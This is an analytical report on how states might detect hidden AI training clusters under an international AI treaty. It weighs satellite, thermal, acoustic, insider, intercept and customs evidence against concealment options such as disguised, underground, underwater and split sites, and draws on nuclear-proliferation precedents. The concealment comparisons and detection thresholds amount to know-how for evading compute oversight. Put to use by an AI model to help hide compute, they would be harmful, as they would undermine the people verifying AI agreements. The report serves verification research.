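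Network traffic and vibration are of limited help in finding a hidden cluster. The heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building, and little of it leaves. Vibration sensors have to be near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten treat them as a way to confirm suspicions about a building that a searcher has already identified.

### Where the 10 MW threshold comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten expect even unhidden sites to become much harder to detect below a threshold of about 10 MW. Their statistics on cooling equipment support this, but the only direct test they cite is *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer that tries to recognize data centers.

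Clymer reports that the program recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed the only four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The smallest was a university cluster. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results would look the same whether the program started to fail at 4 MW or at 9 MW.

Four sites is a very small sample for the lower end, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't report the sample size for the upper end. The size matters because even finding 10 sites out of 10 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 74%, while for 30 out of 30 the figure is about 90%.

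They also don't report how often the program wrongly flagged other buildings. If it wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million would produce a thousand false alarms.

We can't learn much about hiding from the test either. To count a miss, Clymer had to know already that the site was a data center and roughly how much power it had, so a successfully hidden cluster could not have been in the sample. Nothing in Koopmanschap and Barten's account suggests that anyone was trying to hide the sites that were in it.

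Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge some of these problems. They write that the threshold rests on a single open-research analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that scale but doesn't establish the smallest size a searcher could detect. With more effort, analysts might find smaller sites. They also considered only what is technically feasible, not legal or sovereignty obstacles.

The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic. It calls automated detection "primarily conceptual", because a program would need large quantities of training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industrial sites. It also doubts that analysts could find even very large data centers from images without knowing where to look. The two views may be closer than they seem, because Clymer's result is about recognizing a data center, whereas the Federation is mostly worried about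 searching for one, which also requires ruling out all the buildings that aren't data centers. On this evidence, someone who already has a good image of an unhidden site could recognize it as a data center if it is roughly 10 MW or larger. A site might have to be much larger than that to be found in a search of a whole country.

### Hiding on purpose

Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a builder could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one of 100,000 would be difficult. They give no probability, had no tests of concealed sites to draw on, and describe the uncertainty as large.

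The physical evidence does not set an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They base their limit on the 4.5 million chips without a named owner. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving a rough bound on the order of a million chips.

The table compares four proposed ways to hide a large AI cluster. It draws on Koopmanschap and Barten, Teague et al., and Scher and Thiergart, and relies on some judgment where they give no details.

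| Form | What it hides | What still shows | Cost in time and performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise as ordinary industry | The look of a data center; deliveries and staff attract less attention | Heat; a large, steady electricity load or on-site generators | Probably the lowest, since the chips stay together and are easy to repair |
| Underground site | The building and much of its equipment | Excavation, power supply, and heat where it reaches the surface | Digging or adapting a mine; repairs remain practical |
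| Underwater site | The building, its equipment and, in most open water, its heat | Shipyard work, cable laying and repair visits | High, with slow construction and very difficult repairs |
| Many small sites | The total size | More sites, staff, purchases and data links | About 30% more in Scher and Thiergart's example; slow links between sites |

Teague and his co-authors worry most about clusters disguised as ordinary industry, because equipment would arrive in ordinary shipments and workers' comings and goings would look normal. A searcher could still look for the cluster's electricity use and heat. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that these traces don't depend on appearance, so a building that looks normal from above may still draw an abnormal amount of power. This is a good reason to combine methods, but the searcher needs access to power data, which is easiest to get in a country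 whose utilities cooperate. A state that was cheating would be unlikely to arrange that cooperation.

An underground site is easiest to detect while it is being dug. Scher and Thiergart note that governments already use several methods to detect underground construction and could apply them to data centers. After that, searchers would have to rely on the site's power supply, its waste heat, and seismic sensors close enough to pick up its fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a builder might be able to suppress the vibrations. Teague and his co-authors think underwater sites may be harder to detect after construction than underground or disguised ones, but that this probably doesn't make up for the difficulty of hiding their construction.

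It is less clear whether splitting a cluster helps hide it. Each of the 20 sites in Scher and Thiergart's example of a split training run would draw about 5 MW. Clymer's sample had no sites in that range, so his program's ability to recognize one is untested. But splitting also gives searchers 20 chances to find the cluster. If they had an independent 5% chance of finding each site, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. For splitting to be safer for the cheater than using a single site with a 50% chance of discovery, the chance of finding each small site would have to be below about 3.4%.

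This result depends partly on the assumption that the sites would be detected independently. They would probably share suppliers, designs and data links, so finding one could lead to the others. But an inspector who found a single site of 5,000 chips might not realize it was part of something larger. Splitting the cluster would also reduce performance, since chips at different sites exchange data much more slowly than chips in one building. Public demonstrations of training over slow links have involved models well below the frontier.

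### Clusters on the seabed

Underwater sites are the only form of concealment here that anyone has studied in much detail. Teague and his co-authors considered a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needing 150 to 200 MW. It would take 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. That is far more power than anyone has used underwater. Microsoft's Project Natick, which operated off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, drew 240 kW and had no AI chips. The Chinese company Highlander had a facility off Shanghai running at 2.3 MW in May 2026, but it isn't completely submerged.

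The authors first asked whether a satellite would notice the warmth. The temperature rise depends on how much water carries the heat away each second:

ΔT = P ÷ (c × v × w × d)

P is the heat released, c is the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of seawater by one degree (about 4 million joules), v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the cluster, and d is the depth of the water the heat mixes into. For a 200 MW cluster 100 meters wide, with heat mixing to a depth of 10 meters, a current of 0.17 meters per second would keep the temperature rise to 0.3 °C. Coastal currents are usually faster than that, and sea surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in steadier regions, so satellite images would probably show nothing unusual.

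The authors regard calm lakes and sheltered inlets, by contrast, as effectively unusable for anyone trying to avoid thermal detection. They estimate that 150 MW released into a lake would warm its surface by about 0.7 °C if the heat mixed through 35 meters of water, and by about 2.4 °C if summer layering confined it to the top 10 meters.

Two apparent counterexamples do little to change this. Researchers have used satellites to track the warm plume from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but the plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its warm water at the surface from a single point. SatVu's new high-resolution thermal satellite can't measure sea temperatures accurately because it records a single band of mid-wave infrared. Accurate measurements require two bands at longer wavelengths to correct for water vapor in the air.

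Sound might work better, at least at short range. The pods' transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and the authors estimate that a hydrophone could detect them from 5 to 20 kilometers away. Territorial waters extend about 22 kilometers from the coast, so another state would probably have to place hydrophones inside them without permission. The American network of submarine-tracking hydrophones relies on a sound channel in deep water and would detect much less near the coast. The hum would also be hard to attribute, because ships' generators, offshore platforms and wind farms produce the same tone. The authors estimate that the whole cluster would be quieter than a single offshore wind turbine. To confirm that a sound came from a data center, the other state would probably have to send an underwater vehicle with sonar, which the host state might detect.

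Construction offers a much better chance of detection. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the pods would need similar pressure vessels. By the paper's estimate, the world has about 60 cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the heavy power cables such a cluster needs. These ships carry transponders that report their position, and radar satellites can help find a ship that has switched its transponder off. A monitor would therefore have few shipyards and vessels to watch. But it would have no way to identify a cable laid before monitoring began, or one that looked like part of a normal commercial project.

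Maintenance could expose the site later. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many of these would not need a repair crew, and Natick's sealed capsule had an unusually low rate of server failures. But repairing a network connection often means unplugging or cleaning a part by hand. The operator of an underwater cluster would have to bring pods to the surface, which a satellite might see, or install a lot of spare equipment and accept delays.

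All of these figures come from calculations, some of them accurate only to an order of magnitude. Nobody has tried to detect an underwater cluster of this size, because none is known to exist. The study's conclusion about construction seems the most reliable, since it depends on counting shipyards and ships rather than on modeling the sea.

### Ordinary data centers as camouflage

A searcher who finds a data center still has to work out whether it is an AI cluster. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to tell AI data centers from others. A large data center that stores photographs and runs company software also has cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The amount of cooling sometimes helps. Epoch AI used it to distinguish the zones of Huawei's Horinger campus that could support AI from the one that could not. But that campus was already known to belong to a company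 that makes AI chips, and a searcher would have less evidence about an unfamiliar building.

A large AI cluster could hide among many ordinary data centers. In *Compute at Scale* (2023), Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, with 70% confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. They said the first figure was probably too low because it left out some Chinese sites and some data centers that companies run for themselves. It also predates most of the current AI building boom.

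Nobody seems to have published a comparable worldwide count since then, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that no comprehensive public database of data center locations exists. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by the energy project tracking company Cleanview, gives a partial indication of growth. Its list covers only planned projects in the United States, some of which may never be built, so it can't simply be added to the 2023 figure. But it suggests that the number of data centers has grown.

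Ordinary commercial secrecy makes undeclared clusters harder to identify. Cleanview found that developers often work for as long as they can through opaque holding companies, such as Wildcat LLC, which belonged to Meta. An unknown owner and an uninformative name are therefore weak evidence of cheating, because many legitimate data centers have both.

Searchers could manage the number of candidate sites if they had some way to rule out the innocent ones. Suppose a country had 1,000 data centers above 10 MW and outside evidence ruled out 95% of them. Analysts or inspectors could plausibly check the remaining 50. Below 1 MW, ruling out 95% would still leave many hundreds of sites or more, and the candidates would include hospitals and warehouses as well as data centers.

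A state could also put an undeclared cluster inside a known data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of hidden rooms and suggests that inspectors check a building's design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. If the extra chips used only a small part of the site's power and cooling, an analyst studying overhead imagery would see nothing unusual.

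## What can state intelligence learn that open-source analysts cannot?

Satellite images can't show extra AI chips in the back room of an ordinary data center. A state might learn about them from the electrician who wired the room or by reading the operator's email, but open-source analysts almost never get this kind of information. This difference in access is the main reason to think open-source findings understate what states could detect, and it matters more than the better cameras on government satellites.

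Governments rarely describe how they collect intelligence, so most of what the public knows comes from leaks, declassified programs, court cases and accusations against other governments. These sources show that a method exists and has worked against some target, but only a few of them concern AI chips.

### Cameras, radar and heat sensors

In the early 1970s, American spy satellites could capture about a hundred times more detail than civilian ones. The table lists publicly available figures for several satellites since then.

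| Year | Satellite | Finest detail | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Hexagon, US government | 60–90 cm | US government release, 2011 |
| 1972 | Landsat 1, US civilian | About 80 m | Published specification |
| 1999 | Ikonos, commercial | About 80 cm | Published specification |
| 2014 | WorldView-3, commercial | About 31 cm | Published specification |
| 2019 | US spy satellite | About 10 cm | Outside analysts' estimate from one photograph |
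| 2020 | CSO-2, French military | About 20 cm | Press reports |
| 2025 | Clarity-1, commercial | 10 cm | Design target |

The 2019 figure comes from a picture of an Iranian launch site that Donald Trump posted on social media. Commercial images on general sale are now within about a factor of three of it, and physics limits how much further governments can go. The smallest detail a telescope can separate is roughly

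r = 1.22 × λ × h ÷ D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, h is the satellite's height and D is the diameter of its mirror. Outside experts usually credit the American satellites with mirrors about 2.4 meters across. From 270 kilometers up, in visible light, such a mirror could separate details of about 7 centimeters. To do much better, a government would need a larger mirror or a lower orbit.

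At 10-centimeter resolution, an analyst could probably see the small fans on air-cooled chillers, which are generally not visible at 50 centimeters. Government images might therefore let analysts measure smaller sites that nobody is hiding. But the chillers at a 1 MW cluster look like a hotel's, so sharper images would not help analysts tell the two apart.

Commercial companies have also caught up with governments in how often they take images, at least for searching large areas. The American company Planet has photographed most of the Earth's land almost daily since 2017, at a resolution of 3 to 4 meters. Governments buy commercial images too. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, signed contracts with three commercial companies. Governments' remaining advantage is in watching one suspicious building closely, because an agency can point its own satellites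 there whenever their orbits allow, without telling a company which building it cares about.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Analysts can compare radar images from different dates to measure ground movements of about a centimeter, which might expose tunneling for an underground cluster. Radar wouldn't reveal chips under a metal roof. Commercial companies already sell radar images with a resolution of 25 centimeters or finer, and the US government has not published figures for its current radar satellites, so outsiders can't say how large its lead is.

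Heat is harder to disguise than appearance. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising for detecting concealed data centers, though they suggest that a builder could pump the heat into a large body of water. A government sensor that could measure the heat from a single roof would help identify a data center disguised as a warehouse, but it would help less with one disguised as a bakery or foundry, because those buildings normally give off a lot of heat.

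These limits arise because a builder who puts chips in a former factory is trying to make the data center look like something else from the outside. If the disguise works, a sharper photograph only shows more detail of what looks like a factory. Suppose 1,000 buildings in a region could plausibly hold the cluster. Sharper images might not rule out any of them, but an informant who names one building, and is right only half the time, gives the agency an even chance of finding the cluster in a single visit. Satellites, heat sensors and vibration sensors also become more useful once the agency knows where to point them.

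### Insiders, intercepts and access to networks

Someone who works on a cluster could answer every question a treaty raises, including where the chips are, how many there are, and what their owner is training on them. Large AI projects employ many such people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These totals probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers.

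The chance that an insider reveals a cluster depends heavily on how many insiders there are. If each of 500 people had an independent 1-in-500 chance of talking to a foreign government in a given year, the chance that at least one would talk would be 63%. With 50 people, it would be about 10%. The 1-in-500 figure is illustrative, and a state hiding a cluster would try to lower it by vetting and monitoring its staff. According to the same paper, automated AI research could reduce the number of people needed. People would presumably still have to install the racks and repair the cooling.

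Recruiting foreign insiders is also dangerous, especially in China, the country that matters most here. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. The CIA's director said in 2023 that the agency had made progress rebuilding its network. Outsiders can't tell how many of its current sources, if any, know about data centers.

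Insiders can also lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist, and American officials used his account to help justify the 2003 invasion. A false report of an AI cluster would be easier to correct if inspectors could enter the building, since they would easily see whether it held racks of chips. Without inspections, a convincing liar could cause a false alarm that lasts for years.

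Intercepted messages and access to computer networks can reveal some of the same information without a recruit. In 2014, newspapers published documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden showing that the US National Security Agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters. Huawei now makes AI chips and runs the Horinger campus. Whether the agency still has access isn't public. If it does, it could learn how many chips Huawei makes. It could also learn who receives them, which Epoch AI cannot.

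Network access could also let a state read foreign electricity records, which open-source analysts generally can't. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of US energy and water organizations, among others. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing for sabotage, not studying electricity use. But an intruder in a utility's systems might be able to find a "warehouse" that draws a steady 20 MW all night. Such a search wouldn't reveal a small cluster or a site that runs on its own generators.

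A careful builder would keep the cluster off the internet and encrypt its communications. These measures would protect the chips better than the wider project, because the cooling contractor, the construction company and the local utility probably use ordinary email and phones. Even encrypted traffic can show who is talking to whom. To close these gaps, the builder would have to bring more of the work inside a secret organization, which would take extra time and money.

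### Shipments, payments and suppliers

Customs and purchase records can help estimate how many chips might be missing, and some of this information is public. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records in exports to China. Much of the difference arises because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went next. A server made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between the two only in China's figures.

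The mismatch is evidence of an indirect route but doesn't prove smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and his co-authors infer that many of the servers contain AI chips from the average price of those arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia, which is $350,000 to $450,000 each. They also claim, partly from private data that they sell to subscribers, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 GW have ended up in China. At 0.44 to 1 kW per H100-equivalent, that would be about 1.5 to 3.4 million H100-equivalents. Most of this range is above Epoch AI's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled through 2025, although the newer claim covers a longer period and perhaps a wider set of chips.

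A government can investigate the shipments behind these totals. It can read individual shipping declarations, question the freight company, subpoena a reseller in its own country and send someone to check whether the servers are where the buyer said they would be. Wasil and colleagues cite the Blue Lantern program, through which the US State Department checks the buyers and users of exported weapons technology, as a precedent for such inspections. They also describe a bank's report of suspicious payments in the early 2010s that exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million.

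Like sellers' accounts, customs and banking records reveal least about chips that a state makes itself, buys in its own currency and moves on government trucks. Smugglers who depend on foreign chips have more trouble hiding them, but they can use shell companies and split up shipments. The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель на запрещенных к экспорту в Китай* summarizes reports from December 2025 that smugglers had taken servers apart before delivering the chips to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

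Chip sellers might tip off a government, but they are not neutral. When those December reports appeared, Nvidia said it had received no tips about fake data centers set up to deceive it and called such smuggling far-fetched, though it promised to follow up any tip it got. Nvidia loses sales if governments tighten the rules, so its doubts are weaker evidence than a neutral party's would be. It does know its customers, and according to the same summary it was planning technology to track where its chips are. Location records would help a government far more than a sales total, if the chips kept reporting and their owners couldn't fake the location.

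### How far treaty proposals rely on these sources

Wasil and colleagues call national technical means a valuable starting point, but their evidence consists mainly of precedents from other fields, some far removed from AI treaties. For whistleblowers, for example, they cite three people who received $83 million from the US government after reporting misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch. An engineer at a secret Chinese cluster would face a very different choice. The paper also lists a way to evade each method, such as placing a data center in a power plant to mask its energy use.

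Scher and Thiergart are less confident about finding buildings. They mention human sources, cyber operations and power-grid analysis as ways to find undisclosed sites, but they expect a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips drawing about 6 MW. They think a search for data centers might work if a treaty only had to catch clusters of more than 50,000 chips. For smaller clusters, they would track chips from the factory onward, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. They base these views on calculations, earlier research and conversations with experts.

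*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives intelligence agencies a larger role. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification, including national intelligence, whistleblower programs, interviews and technical monitoring of chips. In principle, a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. Satellite images and open-source information are only supplements, because a determined cheater could get around them. The paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and rates the effectiveness of intelligence as "unclear". It lists open research problems but omits those for the intelligence layer, partly because the research is unclassified.

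*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the most detailed comparison, rating how useful each source is at different cluster sizes. For checking on another state, it rates satellites "very useful" at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no use at 100. Whistleblowers and supply-chain tracking remain very useful down to 16. Human intelligence, which it groups with interviews, is only somewhat useful at every size.

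That last rating is hard to reconcile with the rating for whistleblowers, since both depend on insiders who talk. Perhaps the proposal assumes that foreign inspectors would conduct only a limited number of interviews. The ratings are judgments, and none of the four proposals tested its methods on a hidden AI cluster. They agree that images are weak evidence when sites are small or disguised, but disagree about how much information from people can make up for that, and few facts are available to settle the question.

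Speed also matters because the draft treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a limit that 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach in 1.2 days. A cluster of 1,000 would take about 12 days, and one of 100 would take about 117. An agency that found the 10,000-chip cluster a week after it was switched on could already be too late, so it would need a tip during construction or while the chips are in transit.

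### What governments have revealed about hidden chips

The most specific public claim about a hidden cluster concerns DeepSeek. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the company had trained its latest model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which US rules bar from export to China (Telegraph India, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). The official said the chips were "likely" at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, and that the US expected the company to remove technical signs of their use.

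Reuters didn't name the official, who declined to say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances. The Information, a technology news site, had already reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips for its next model. The official added the government's confirmation and the rough location.

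Nine months later, outsiders found a way to check part of the claim. Before training a model, software fills it with random numbers in a pattern that depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of the pattern survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports which chip types could have produced the traces in published models. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, matched Nvidia's older Hopper generation, while both versions of V4, from April 2026, matched Blackwell.

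This is strong evidence. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The best chance match was expected to be about 8 standard deviations above random noise, while the strongest match for each of the six Chinese models that matched Blackwell was between 49 and 1,385. The traces identify the chips that set up the model, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that the same chips trained it. If DeepSeek tried to remove the signs of American chips, it did not remove these traces.

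The location is still unconfirmed. Outsiders can't tell from a model where its chips were, and Mahadik (2026) points out in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that some Chinese companies use chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia is allowed to sell Blackwells. The official was probably right about the type of chip, but outsiders have only the official's word that the chips were in Inner Mongolia.

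Unemployment Labs estimates that the larger version of V4 needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a wide margin of error. Each does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so together they would match 5,000 to 6,000 H100s. They would draw perhaps 2 to 6 MW, which is below the 10 MW at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably identify data centers. If the official had the right site, the lead probably came from people, intercepted messages or purchase records. But the training run may have used only a fraction of the chips in a much larger building, and then satellites could have helped too.

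American officials made a similar accusation on the record in July. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, a type of Blackwell, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (The Straits Times, *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*). Moonshot had not responded publicly by the next day (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Nvidia's boss disagreed with the White House account (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

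Kratsios had also accused Moonshot of copying an American model, Anthropic's Fable, by training on its answers. Some industry experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of the Chinese model's abilities, because the two models were released so close together. Outside evidence gives more support to his claim about the chips. Traces in Moonshot's Kimi K3 match either the GB300 or the similar GB200, but they can't show whether Moonshot owned the servers or whether any were in Thailand.

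An earlier dispute remains unresolved. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s despite the export ban. Nvidia replied that its review pointed to H800s, a weaker version that DeepSeek had bought legally. The fingerprint can't be used to tell which account is right, because H100s and H800s leave the same traces.

Criminal cases provide firmer evidence, since defendants can challenge it in court, but they reveal more about shipments than about clusters. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, or less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China through 2025. The case shows that investigators can catch a smuggling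 network, but not that they know where the rest of the smuggled chips went.

Cases like these, in which a state is searching and the other side has reasons to hide, are the rarest in the comparison. They give some support to the view that civilian results understate state ability, because no open-source analyst had published a location for DeepSeek's Blackwells. But officials choose which findings to reveal, and they made the DeepSeek claim during an argument in Washington over how many chips to sell to China. Nobody outside government knows how many hidden clusters they have missed. DeepSeek also publishes its models, which gave outsiders something to test, and a government running a secret cluster would be unlikely to do that.

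### Whether states know everything civilians know

An agency can download Epoch AI's database in a few minutes, so it should be able to match anything analysts have published. Matching what they could still find is harder, because permits, local news and company filings are useful only once someone reads them with data centers in mind.

A case from 2024 suggests that governments can miss what a private company finds. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, opened one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, despite American rules that should have prevented this. TSMC then alerted the US government. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, later reported that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million such chips. American officials may have suspected this earlier, but if they knew, they failed to stop the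 diversion.

Limited staff is one likely reason for such failures. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, reported that the Commerce Department had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Language is another likely reason. To use Chinese construction notices, an agency needs people who can read them and who know that a "completion acceptance filing" might contain information about an AI cluster. Analysts with those skills are also needed for work on missiles, ships and Taiwan.

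States don't always examine the information they collect. In 2004, three years after the September 11 attacks made terrorism the FBI's top priority, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the bureau had more than 120,000 hours of untranslated recordings from terrorism and spying investigations. Secrecy can also keep agencies from sharing what they know. Before the attacks, the CIA knew that two of the future hijackers had links to al-Qaeda and that at least one had a US visa, but it did not make sure that the FBI knew. Evidence of an AI cluster might be similarly divided, with customs officers holding a shipping record, a signals agency holding a phone call and an energy department having the expertise to recognize the power supply.

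The volume of public information can make this even harder. Ulrich and colleagues warned in 2019 that governments would have to sort through more conflicting claims and that private companies could outbid them for people with AI skills. AI tools may have made the sorting easier since then. Governments would still have to decide that data centers are worth searching for, though a treaty would probably settle that.

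Rules also determine what information a government receives. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials worried in June 2026 that a gap in American export rules had let Chinese companies buy Nvidia Blackwell chips through overseas subsidiaries. If the rules required no license, the government presumably had no license application to read. *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026) describes rules the Commerce Department announced in November against another route, in which Chinese companies train models on American chips in other countries' data centers. Like the planned license rules, these should give Washington more information about foreign sites.

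The assumption that states know at least as much as civilians is therefore reasonable for a large intelligence service that has made AI clusters a priority. It is much weaker for a service that has not, and even where it holds, the information may be slow to reach someone who can act on it.

### States without large intelligence services

Almost all of the evidence above concerns the United States and, to a lesser extent, China. Few other governments could break into a chipmaker's network or recruit an engineer in Inner Mongolia. Even France, which has some of the best military imaging satellites outside the great powers, gets pictures only modestly sharper than commercial ones. Many governments have no imaging satellites of that quality and buy images from the same companies as civilian analysts.

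Detecting undeclared clusters would also be harder for the United States than for China. A Chinese agency could learn a lot about ordinary American clusters from public sources, while American agencies start with less public information about China and have to collect more secretly. The difference might be smaller for a concealed American military cluster, but the United States would probably find it harder to hide one because reporters and local officials can ask questions about it.

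*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that weaker states could rely on stronger ones. A third country might trust the United States and China to catch each other's cheating, since each would have an interest in doing so. That seems reasonable while the two remain rivals who both want the treaty to work. It would fail if they agreed to ignore each other's violations, or if the suspected cheater were a friend of the only state able to find its cluster. Weaker states might then be left with roughly what open-source analysts could tell them.

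## How well have states found each other's hidden nuclear facilities?

No government has published results from a search for hidden AI clusters. But governments have searched for hidden nuclear and missile sites for decades, and inspections, defectors and official briefings have made part of that record public. This is the best available evidence of how well states find facilities that their builders are trying to hide.

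A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium, which comes from reactors, or highly enriched uranium, which comes from enrichment plants that raise the share of one uranium isotope. Producing this material is the hardest step, so a state that wants to build a bomb in secret usually has to hide a reactor or an enrichment plant. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Proliferation Case Studies*, governments before 1991 accepted that a state could run a secret program away from inspected sites, but assumed that national intelligence would detect it.

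### Six hidden sites

In the table, a site counts as identified once a state knew or strongly suspected the site's purpose. Several dates are estimates because officials have not said exactly when they found Fordow or the Chinese silos.

| Site | Work began | States identified it | Public knew | What gave it away | Delay before identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, electromagnetic enrichment | 1982 | May–June 1991 | Mid-1991 | A defector and UN inspectors | About 9 years |
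| Iran, Natanz enrichment plant | By 2001 | Suspected during 2001 | August 2002 | Publicly, an exile group; US sources undisclosed | Probably a year or so |
| Syria, Al Kibar reactor | Probably 2001 | Spring 2007 | September 2007 (bombing); April 2008 (US evidence) | Photographs from inside | About 6 years |
| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | 2006, after earlier work in 2002–04 | Some time before 2009 | September 2009 | Undisclosed intelligence | Unclear, at most about 3 years from 2006 |
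| North Korea, Yongbyon enrichment hall | April 2009, by North Korea's account | Unclear | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visitors | 19 months, if no state found it earlier |
| China, missile silo fields | March 2020 (first field) | Probably before June 2021 | June–August 2021 | Satellite images of the covers over the silos | Probably under 15 months |

Iraq's program is the clearest failure of detection. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses large magnets to separate uranium atoms of slightly different weight. The United States had used the method for its first atomic bombs and then dropped it. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes two assumptions that helped Iraq avoid detection. Intelligence agencies expected to spot such a large, power-intensive project early, and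 American and Russian experts didn't believe anyone would choose such an outdated method.

Davis and Kay, who took part in the UN inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. The main plant, at Tarmiya north of Baghdad, had a 175 MW substation fed by an underground line from a larger one several kilometers away. Instead of putting air defenses and rings of fences at the site, Iraq closed off the whole surrounding area. Iraq also ordered the iron for its magnets from Europe in rough shapes that wouldn't attract attention, and finished the pieces at home.

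During the war, American analysts thought Tarmiya might be a missile factory or a plant that enriched uranium in centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders. Then a plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out, which convinced the Americans that the site was important. They destroyed it, along with an identical complex at Ash Sharqat, but still misunderstood its purpose. UN inspectors who visited in May 1991 ruled out centrifuges and missiles. While they were in Iraq, a man fled the country and said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic project. His account made it much easier to work out what both sites were for.

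Eight of the 70 planned separators at Tarmiya were running when the bombing stopped work there. The full set could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year. Foreign governments learned this in time only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

The search for Syria's reactor went better, though slowly. According to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American officials judged by 2003 that contacts between Syria and North Korean nuclear officials were probably about nuclear work, but they did not know where it was being done. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in eastern Syria, and a search of satellite images found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates. The briefing dates this discovery to 2005 or 2006, while a US diplomatic cable published by Scoop (2008) dates it to the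 fall of 2006.

Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid an outline much like that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The building had no visible cooling system or heavy electrical supply, so the Americans couldn't tell what it was. In the spring of 2007, Israeli officials brought them conclusive evidence. American analysts now had dozens of handheld photographs of the reactor under construction, and matched the doors, windows and holes in its walls to those in the satellite images. Later press accounts say that Israeli agents had copied the photographs from a Syrian official's computer. Israel bombed the building on September 6, 2007. According to the cable, the reactor could have been only weeks from operating.

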